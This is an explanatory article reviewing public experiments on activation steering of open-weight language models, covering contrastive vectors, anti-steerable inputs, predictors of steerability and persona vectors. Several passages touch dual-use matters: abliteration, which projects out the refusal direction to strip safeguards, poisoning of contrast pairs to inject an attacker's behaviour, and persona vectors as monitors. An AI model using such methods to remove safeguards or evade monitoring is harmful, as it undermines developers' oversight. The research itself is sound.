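# How reliable is activation steering? Evidence from public experiments on open-weight models

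## What is activation steering, and who experiments with it?

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An experimenter finds a direction in the space of those numbers, for example one that separates flattering answers from frank ones, and then adds, removes or limits it as the model runs. The prompt stays the same and so, in the basic version, do the model's parameters. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only over the internet do not normally give. Most public experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

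Hobbyists with laptops, independent researchers, research fellows and public institutes have all published results on activation steering, but some tested their results far more than others. The reliability of these results matters because developers would like to use steering as a safeguard, and because the same operations can also remove safeguards.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and its values at a given layer are the token's activation there. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Can a Linear Program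 Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) studies a small model whose residual stream has 1,024 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

Every later layer takes the running total as input, so adding a vector at a middle layer affects everything the model computes afterwards. This is why one vector can change the tone of a whole answer.

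Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. On this view, a longer step along the "honesty" direction produces more honesty, and adding steps along two different directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both claims. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added, and a pair of vectors whose sum steers toward a task unrelated to either. Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors trained for this purpose are artificial in a way that averages of ordinary activations are not, and replies that an average in such a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should say exactly what it is. This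 reply seems fair. Hewitt also grants that additive steering often works well, so the counterexamples support only the limited conclusion that successful steering with a vector does not show that the vector means the same thing at every strength.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual starting point is a set of contrast pairs, prompts or answers that differ in the target behaviour and as little as possible in anything else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the version that most later work copies or criticises, contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each pair consists of two copies of one multiple-choice question. The first copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the second with the letter of the opposite answer. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activation at the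 answer letter, subtracts the second from the first, and averages over all N pairs:

steering vector = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, answer showing the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where a(…) is the activation at one layer. The average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages, hence the common name "difference of means". Whatever the question itself contributes ought to cancel in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs ought to remove much of the remaining noise. The answer letter does not cancel by itself. If the behaviour always sat under the letter A, the result would partly be a vector for the letter A. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, who tried CAA on 40 datasets, therefore randomised which letter stood for the behaviour.

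Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the first pair, the activations are (2, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference is (1, 2). In the second pair, they are (2.4, 1.2) and (1, 0), and their difference is (1.4, 1.2). The average difference is (1.2, 1.6). Its length is 2, so dividing it by 2 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

Not every paper divides the vector by its length. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses vectors of unit length, Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw average, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, scale their vectors by the typical size of an activation at the given layer. The steering strength is the number by which researchers multiply the vector before adding it, so it has no common unit across papers. In the toy case, a strength of 1 on the raw average equals a strength of 2 on the unit vector.

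### Three operations

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For an activation h = (3, 1) and the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is the component of h along v, or how far h already extends in the direction of v.

The simplest edit is addition, which replaces h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. With α = 2, the result is (4.2, 2.6), and the component along v rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A negative α lowers the component.

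Projecting out v replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Here h·v is 2.6, so the edit subtracts 2.6v, or (1.56, 2.08), and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. The best-known direction to remove this way is the refusal direction, which a model's refusals largely depend on.

Activation capping keeps the component within a set range. For a floor τ, Lu and colleagues write it as h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0). This leaves h unchanged if the component is already above the floor, and otherwise raises the component to the floor. With a floor of 3, the component is 0.4 too low, so the result is h + 0.4v = (3.24, 1.32). Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling.

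The operations come apart more clearly with a second activation, (5, 1), whose component along v is 3.8:

| Operation | Result for (3, 1) | Component along v | Result for (5, 1) | Component along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Add 2v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | (6.2, 2.6) | 5.8 |
| Project out v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (2.72, −2.04) | 0 |
| Floor of 3 | (3.24, 1.32) | 3 | (5, 1) | 3.8 |

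Adding shifts both activations by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as one of the major limitations of CAA, because it means the steering strength alone does not determine how the model then behaves. Projecting out and capping both measure the component first, and capping leaves activations already in range unchanged.

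### Run-time edits, weight edits, prompts and fine-tuning

Code can perform all three operations at run time by intercepting the activation, changing it and passing it on. Removing the code restores the original model. Another option is to change the weights, the stored parameters that produce the activations. The edit is then part of the model file and requires no extra code.

Only some steering edits can be built into a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that projecting out a direction can be merged into a weight matrix because both operations are linear. Hobbyists call this abliteration when it is applied to the refusal direction. The same paper holds that weights cannot absorb a constant offset such as αv. That is correct for matrices but slightly too strong in general, because some layers also have a bias, a constant they add regardless of the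 input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing such a bias. Capping involves a threshold, which changing a matrix or a bias cannot reproduce, so in this form it remains a run-time edit.

A public dispute in November 2026 concerned how similar weight edits are to activation steering. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model by editing 0.016% of its weights, without any training. The small model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly because it stopped getting stuck in loops of repeated text. They presented this as a new way of programming networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering along a fixed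 direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Barry also found that a steering vector has the same effect. The gain in the score was real under either description, but the equivalence shows that a weight edit need not be different in kind from steering.

Prompting and fine-tuning are the older ways of changing a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the input tokens, while fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples. Fine-tuning requires repeated backward passes through the network to calculate the weight changes, whereas CAA needs only forward passes. Panickssery and colleagues report that making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two to fine-tune the same model.

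Combining the methods gives mixed results. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. It was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, adding the vector lowered the figure from 0.63 to 0.60. Applying steering to a fine-tuned model moved the behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours they tested.

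People argued from the start about whether steering does better than fine-tuning on equal terms. In the discussion of the forum version, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, a commenter asked how anyone knew that steering had reduced sycophancy more than fine-tuning could have. Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 2 was not a fair comparison because Meta had not used the same data. One participant proposed testing this by fine-tuning on the same pairs that produced the vector and changing only the layer where the vector is added. The paper fine-tunes on the same questions but changes the whole model, so it answers only part of the challenge.

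### From GPT-2-XL to shared vectors

The public line of work began in May 2023 with forum experiments on GPT-2-XL, a four-year-old OpenAI model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues wrote up the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Two of the seven authors listed themselves as independent researchers, and the paper credits the term "steering vector" to Subramani and colleagues (2022). Each vector came from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues later argued that this method did not work consistently across behaviours and was fragile when the prompt changed, so they used hundreds of pairs instead.

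Hobbyists took up steering through a different paper. *Representation Engineering* (2023) described ways to read and manipulate concepts such as honesty inside a model, and the researchers, from the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, released their code. In January 2024 the blogger Theia Vogel published *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* together with a software package that produced a vector in about a minute. Instead of the average, Vogel used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which a set of differences varies most. The post's examples include happy, lazy and left-wing versions of Mistral-7B, made with vectors that resembled what researchers now call persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Vogel also showed how sensitive the method is to steering strength. With the honesty vector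 subtracted, the model's excuse for being late to work was that the sky had been green, but at a slightly lower strength it told a plausible lie about a work event. Later that year Anthropic released the best-known public demonstration of steering, Golden Gate Claude, a version of its own model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

Experimenters now often start from files that others have shared. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, worked on a MacBook with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The baseline was a vector that made the model answer in capitals, which others had posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Makwana then tried to build vectors from only a few words naming the concept. This worked for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals but was brittle for complex ones. Institutions also run or support steering experiments. Shone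 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open-weight models with the outputs of single neurons as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The UK AI Security Institute has used steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

These communities use the word "control" differently. Vogel and many hobbyists call a steering vector a "control vector" because it controls the model. In experimental papers, a "control" is a baseline for comparison. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as its controls, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds, including vectors made from the real contrast pairs with the labels shuffled. Because "control vector" can mean either the steering vector or the baseline, "comparison vector" is a safer name for the baseline.

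### Five senses of "reliable"

The claim that steering is reliable can mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Steering can increase the intended behaviour on average while reducing it on many individual inputs, so a test that reports only the mean can't show whether the vector works on each input. Tan and colleagues measured the effect separately for every question and found "anti-steerable" inputs, on which steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour.

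Another question is specificity, which is whether a vector works because of the concept it is named after or whether any vector of that size would work as well. *How Far Can You Steer?* gives evidence that size alone does not explain the effect for CAA. On questions not used to make the vectors, the mean shift toward the intended behaviour was 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of equal length. But a vector that outperforms random ones could still encode something other than the named concept, such as a preference for a position in the list of answers.

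A steering vector can have its intended effect and still damage other aspects of the output. With Vogel's psychedelic vector, a model's pitch for a television show had the right mood but then degenerated into strings of repeated characters. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of free text fell at large strengths, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed at the strengths they used. But they ran MMLU as a two-option multiple-choice test, so the steady scores are weak evidence that steering leaves written answers intact. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models containing hidden behaviours and warned that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

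Steering vectors may be transferred to new prompts or new models. Tan and colleagues made vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another. Vectors that worked in the first setting tended to work in the second, though less well on average, and for several concepts they were brittle. Unrelated models do not share an activation space, so researchers normally transfer the method for making a vector rather than the vector itself. Closely related models are an exception. Lu and colleagues took a direction from chat-trained models and used it to steer the base models they were trained from.

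Finally, other people should be able to get the same result. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 forum post, used contrast pairs in which one prompt told a Qwen model that a machine would grade its answers and the other that a human would. A reader rebuilt the experiment with code written by Claude, published the code, and confirmed the main result while calling the work rushed. The original vector raised a score for power-seeking from 19 to 33, while a random comparison vector raised it only to 24. The reader also tried two narrower vectors. The "evaluator-only" vector raised the score to 42 and the "criterion-only" vector lowered it to 13, which made it less clear what the original vector represents.

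## How often does a steering vector push the model the intended way?

Suppose an experimenter tries a steering vector on ten questions and measures how far each answer moves toward the intended behaviour. Seven answers move by +3 and three by −2. Although 30% of the answers went the wrong way, the mean is (7 × 3 − 3 × 2) / 10 = +1.5, which looks like a success. A vector that moved all ten answers by +1.5 would have the same mean and be far more useful.

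Early papers on steering mostly reported averages of this kind, and Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse the effect question by question.

### Measuring the effect on each question

Most of the questions come from a public collection that a language model wrote for testing other models. It covers more than 100 traits and behaviours, with 1,000 questions for each. Tan and colleagues randomly picked datasets on personality and opinions, and added the ones on sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk that Panickssery and colleagues had used. They made a CAA vector for each dataset in two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, and tested it on held-out questions.

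Before a model produces probabilities for the next token, it gives every token a raw score, the logit. Tan and colleagues define the model's propensity as

propensity = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(opposite answer)

so logits of 4 and 1 give a propensity of 3. They measured propensity at seven steering strengths, some of them negative, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. If a question has propensities of −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, its steerability is 1.5. An anti-steerable question has a negative slope.

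For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and on several datasets these made up almost half of the total. Even where the typical effect was strong, as with corrigibility, its size varied greatly between questions. Where the typical effect was weak, the questions often fell into two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster had effects below zero. A vector with a small mean effect on such a dataset may still have sizeable effects on individual questions, in opposite directions that cancel in the mean.

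However, a negative slope is a change in scores, which may not change the model's answer. If steering lowers the propensity from 6 to 5, the model still picks the same answer almost every time. Many positive slopes would not change the answer either, so the shares of questions with negative and positive slopes probably both overstate how often a user would notice steering going wrong or working.

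### The letter of the answer

Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, but the letters still affected the results. The models were easier to steer when B stood for the behaviour in the corrigibility dataset, and when A did in a dataset on whether the model knows it is a language model. When the answers were "yes" and "no", steering toward "yes" was generally easier. Tan and colleagues call these effects steerability bias.

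Such a bias can produce anti-steerable questions. Suppose a vector raises the propensity by 1 because of the behaviour and favours the answer labelled B by 2. The total shift is 1 + 2 = +3 when B is the answer that shows the behaviour, and 1 − 2 = −1 when A is. Over a balanced dataset, the mean shift is +1, but half of the questions are anti-steerable.

The dataset is already balanced, so balancing it further would not help. The usual corrections for a model's tendency to favor one letter would not help either, because they adjust which answer the model prefers before steering, while steerability bias concerns how much steering changes that preference. In some datasets, the letter and the yes-or-no wording explained a large part of the variation between questions. In others, most of the variation was unexplained, and Tan and colleagues suspect that there are more biases of this sort.

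For many behaviours, steering also had almost no typical effect. Tan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The datasets may be too small or of poor quality, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or the model may represent what people consider one behaviour as several. Much of the later research tries to decide between these explanations.

### Other prompts and a second model

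A developer would use a vector on prompts unlike those used to create it. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the user's message, the system prompt or both, encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. In some tests the two instructions conflicted.

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the results on the original and the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Qwen also lost more steerability on average.

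Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer is weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is a concern for anyone who wants to use steering as a safeguard, because developers usually want to steer a model toward something it would not otherwise do.

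Largely the same behaviours were steerable in both models, with ρ = 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Because the models differ in size, design and training data, Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a small sample for that conclusion, but later work on other models supports it.

### Agreement among the training pairs

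Rephrasing the dataset's prompts did not make steering reliable in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which tested vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average, but with each type the effect varied widely between questions and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly the best.

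The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in different directions, as measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Apparently several distinct directions can steer one behaviour about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that covers 36 datasets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, also reports that behaviours that steered well with one type of prompt tended to steer well with the others. Rephrasing the prompts therefore does little for a behaviour that steers badly.

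In the thesis, Braun looked for the cause in the individual contrast pairs by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the finished steering vector.

In the toy example from the introduction, the differences (1, 2) and (1.4, 1.2) average to (1.2, 1.6). Both have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with that average, so the pairs agree. The differences (−1, −1) and (3.4, 4.2) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are about −0.99 and 1.00, so the first points almost directly against the steering vector. Because both sets of pairs produce the same steering vector, an experimenter cannot tell from the vector alone whether the pairs agreed.

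Braun found that steering was more reliable for datasets in which the pairs agreed more closely, and also for datasets in which the activations for the two kinds of answer lay further apart along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a model does not represent a behaviour as a single direction, because adding one vector is then too simple.

This may well be right, but badly written questions would also produce pairs that disagree, even if the model had a good direction for the behaviour. The experiment changed the type of prompt but kept the same questions, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Several independently written datasets for the same behaviour would be a better test.

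The choice of pairs can matter. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model and found that Astra had built its direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than building the direction from Qwen's own answers, plausibly because short artificial texts can differ in repetition and little else. The evidence covers only one behaviour in one very small model.

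### Predicting success in advance

Steering would be more dependable if an experimenter could tell beforehand which vectors will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested four possible predictors on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the average difference)² / (total variance of the activations for one kind of answer + total variance for the other)

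The numerator measures the gap between the two groups of activations, and the denominator measures the scatter within them. The toy vector has length 2, so the numerator is 2² = 4. If each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/(1 + 1) = 2. If each has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4/(8 + 8) = 0.25, and CAA is averaging over a lot of noise. Calculating the ratio requires only the activations used to compute the vector.

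The table shows the range of each measure's Pearson correlation (r) with steerability across the six models. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the groups relative to their scatter | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Agreement of single pairs with the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
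| Manifold capacity | How few dimensions suffice to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Mean alignment is essentially Braun's measure of agreement, and it predicted steerability nearly as well as the signal-to-noise ratio did on models that Braun had not studied. Across all models and datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, and the same when they instead controlled for differences between layers.

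To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations that mixed a known behaviour direction with other features. The ratio was higher when the steering vector was closer to the true direction (ρ = 0.91), and it correlated much less strongly with the number of other features active at once (ρ = −0.33). This suggests that vectors with a low ratio fail because they don't point in the behaviour's direction. The true direction in a real model is unknown, so this explanation assumes that real activations resemble the artificial ones. Bhattarai and Alhanai also acknowledge that a third factor could drive both the ratio and steerability.

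Their steerability score has the same weakness as the opening example. It is the slope of the mean propensity over a whole dataset, so a vector can score well and still be anti-steerable on a minority of questions. The ratio helps an experimenter choose between behaviours, but it does not identify the inputs on which steering will fail.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Billa, an unaffiliated researcher, starts from the model's output instead. Billa uses the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token scores as if that layer were the last. A concept's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct token scores highest. Billa also trained a small network on the same activations to check whether they contained the answer in a more complicated form.

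This gives three cases. If even the trained network cannot recover the answer, the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, and on Billa's account no steering method can work there. If the network recovers the answer but the logit lens does not, the concept is present but does not line up with the output, so difference-of-means steering fails, although other methods might succeed. If the logit lens also recovers the answer, difference-of-means steering should work.

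Billa tested the prediction on 24 simple concepts with two possible answers each, such as which continent a place belongs to. Linear accessibility predicted the strength of steering with ρ between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. The continent concept had an accessibility of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Concepts about odd and even numbers mostly had accessibilities below 0.05, and steering typically changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. Accessibility measured on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen predicted steering on two larger models almost as well (ρ = 0.85 and 0.88), which fits Tan and colleagues' view that what is steerable is largely the same across models.

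Many of the concepts have near-zero accessibility and, as expected, hardly steer the models, which raises the correlation. Without these concepts, ρ falls to about 0.5 on two of the models but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on three others. Billa attributes the difference to model size. Size can't fully explain it, because the three models with higher correlations include the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which is smaller than either of the other two.

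Steering also failed on two concepts. A concept about odd numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering barely changed the answer because the vector did not point at the word "odd". Gender had an accessibility of 0.50 but a shift of only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the target word, "she", already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But the probability could still have risen by about 0.6, so the small shift still seems unexplained.

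A larger worry is that the method may not extend to more varied tasks. Across five less uniform groups of tasks, including arithmetic and analogies, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18 between accessibility and steering, which was not statistically significant. Billa attributes the weak correlation to differences in prompt format and in the number of possible answers, and designed the 24 uniform concepts to remove those differences. But people who want to steer a model toward honesty have to work with varied prompts. All of the main tests also used one-token answers, but honesty and sycophancy have no single correct token.

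Billa's results complicate the idea that steering depends on how well the two groups of activations are separated. A trained classifier could tell the groups apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. These results are compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's, because a classifier can use a small, consistent difference that would give a poor signal-to-noise ratio. They also show that a model's activations can contain a difference that a classifier can detect but the model doesn't use to choose the next word. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) likewise reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour, though Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

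Makwana's vectors fit the same pattern. They came from a tool related to the logit lens and were brittle for behaviours that a few words cannot describe.

### Questionnaires and actions

Tan and colleagues, Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all measured steering by multiple-choice answers. Panickssery and colleagues had found that these answers generally agree with what a model writes freely. But in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that what models reported about their risk-taking and what they did depended on largely separate directions. They made vectors in nine ways and applied the same vectors at the same strengths while four open-weight models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a task that involved taking risks.

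So a vector can shift a model's self-description in the intended direction without shifting its behavior that way. Many of the persona questions in Tan and colleagues' datasets ask a model what it would say or prefer, so they are closer to the questionnaire than to the task. High steerability on them is limited evidence about actions, at least for traits that resemble risk-taking.

### Faulty training pairs

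Language models write many contrast pairs, and hobbyists share them, so some pairs are bound to be wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted a growing share of the pairs, testing three open-weight models and six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct. Steering was mostly robust to faults in 10–20% of the pairs, whatever the kind of fault.

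Replacing pairs with random strings of characters did the least harm. Swapping the labels, so that the answer showing the behaviour counts as its opposite, did more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped, and those pairs are otherwise typical, the average difference becomes

(1 − p) × v − p × v = (1 − 2p) × v

where v is the correct vector. With 20% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and with 40% it keeps 20%. Its direction stays the same. Anderson and colleagues measured roughly this pattern, and they note that an experimenter who adjusts the steering strength afterwards could undo almost all of the damage.

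An attacker can do more damage by replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour, because this changes the vector's direction. Suppose the intended behaviour has the vector (2, 0), the attacker's behaviour has (0, 2), and the attacker controls 30% of the pairs. The average is (1.4, 0.6), which promotes the intended behaviour but also some of the attacker's. Increasing the steering strength increases both effects. In the experiments, the intended effect weakened and the injected one grew, most clearly when the two behaviours had roughly opposite vectors. When the behaviours were similar, the results were less consistent, and the injected pairs sometimes even improved the intended effect.

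The most effective remedy was to replace the ordinary average with a robust mean, an estimate that a minority of odd data points cannot pull far. Anderson and colleagues used a method by Lee and Valiant, which finds the central part of the data and gives points outside it less weight the further away they are. It repaired most of the damage and had almost no effect on clean data. It was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, because the faulty pairs then lie close to the good ones. Most other robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried did not help.

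Robust means address faulty pairs, but they don't help when a behaviour has no single direction, and Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that steer well. One of these, a preference for immediate rewards, was Tan and colleagues' example of a dataset that splits into two clusters. The models differ, so the results may not conflict. Anderson and colleagues also scored steering by the average over all test questions, which can be high even when steering has the opposite effect on a cluster of them.

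### More models, and the comparison with prompting

Most papers on steering test only a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three techniques other than CAA on up to 36 models. One was DoLa, which compares a model's predictions at early and late layers to make its answers more factual. The others were function vectors and task vectors, which extract a task from worked examples so that the model can perform it without them. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. These results are not direct evidence about CAA, for which different models have tended to agree, but they show that success on two or three models may not carry over to others.

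Even a reliable steering vector may work less well than a prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting steered the models better than every existing method they tested, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of means did best at a separate task, detecting whether a concept is present in a text. So the same kind of direction can be good for detecting a concept but less good for steering the model, as with Billa's classifiers.

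Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly at both tasks. An SAE is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) disputes the conclusion that SAEs are unsuitable for steering. It distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and argues that earlier comparisons found weak results because they selected the wrong features. This agrees with Billa's finding that a vector has to line up with the model's output. It also means that an SAE isn't much use for steering without a good rule for selecting features.

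Anderson and colleagues grant that prompting and fine-tuning sometimes have slightly better effects, but argue that steering is more reliable, especially over long contexts. If so, a test on short answers would understate the value of steering. ReFT-r1, the steering method that Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to the best-performing methods. It learns a single direction by training on labelled examples instead of taking an average. This narrows the gap to prompting but requires a training step, which CAA was meant to avoid.

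Shone and Dunlap instead used vectors already in the model, with no training. Each layer has a part called the MLP, whose neurons each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Each neuron therefore supplies a steering vector that the model already applies in some contexts. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that their vectors steer about as well as trained methods. This is less surprising given that Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. However, neuron vectors may still steer less well than prompting, which beat the trained vectors in Wu and colleagues' test.

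Success depends mostly on choosing the right neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a hobbyist project, pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model up and then down, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When the project reran 580 of the clearest cases with the prompts grouped differently for processing, 536 came out the same. Under strong pushes in general, changing only the grouping changed about a third of the replies. The 4% is a rough figure because a Claude model sorted the replies and no human has checked its labels. It also covers only one question.

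CAA pushes every input by the same amount, including the anti-steerable ones, whereas a neuron's activity depends on the input. Wang and colleagues tried a method in between. They kept the direction of Astra's edit fixed and trained a second vector, called a sensing vector, to set the strength of the push from the current activation. This improved on Astra's original edit in mathematics on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether the same idea would reduce the share of anti-steerable questions in datasets like those of Tan and colleagues.

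## Which character traits can persona vectors control?

Most of the evidence so far comes from multiple-choice questions. But traits such as malice or flattery show mainly in what a model writes, so researchers make persona vectors from whole written answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the standard method in the Anthropic Fellows program, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents the main results. Others have since applied the method to dozens of traits, partly trained models and economic games.

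### From a description to a vector

The method starts from a trait's name and a short description, and language models produce everything else. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one telling the model that it is evil and one telling it that it is helpful. Claude also wrote 40 neutral questions, for example about how to treat animals. The target model answered each question ten times under each prompt. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly an answer showed the trait. Then

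persona vector = mean activation over answers that show the trait − mean activation over answers that do not

where an answer's activation is the average over its tokens. This is the same subtraction as in CAA, but over whole answers, so a preference for the letter A or B cannot get into the vector. Other differences can. If the evil answers are also shorter or ruder than the helpful ones, the vector partly encodes length or rudeness.

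Anthropic tested persona vectors on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the vectors made the models write about unethical acts, flatter the user or invent information. Subtracting them weakened the traits but also somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

The model that writes the prompts does not have to be strong. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several prompt writers for vectors that steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The mean score on PersonalityBench, which tests how well a model takes on a personality, was 9.60 with Claude's prompts and 8.93 with those of a Qwen model of about one billion parameters. Prompting the Llama model without steering scored 8.39, so steering did better than prompting here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

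In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering toward selfishness worked much less well. Moderate strengths made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger ones made it more generous again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

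### Predicting traits from activations

Researchers can also use a persona vector to measure a trait by computing an activation's component along it. Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the component at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the component was larger, the answer generally showed more of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a separate check with prompts at five levels of each trait. The component rose with the level, but only weakly for hallucination.

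These tests are fairly easy because the prompts contain explicit instructions to show the trait or its opposite. A monitor that only distinguished "be evil" from "be helpful" would produce a good correlation. In practice, a monitor would have to detect gradual drift without such instructions in the prompt.

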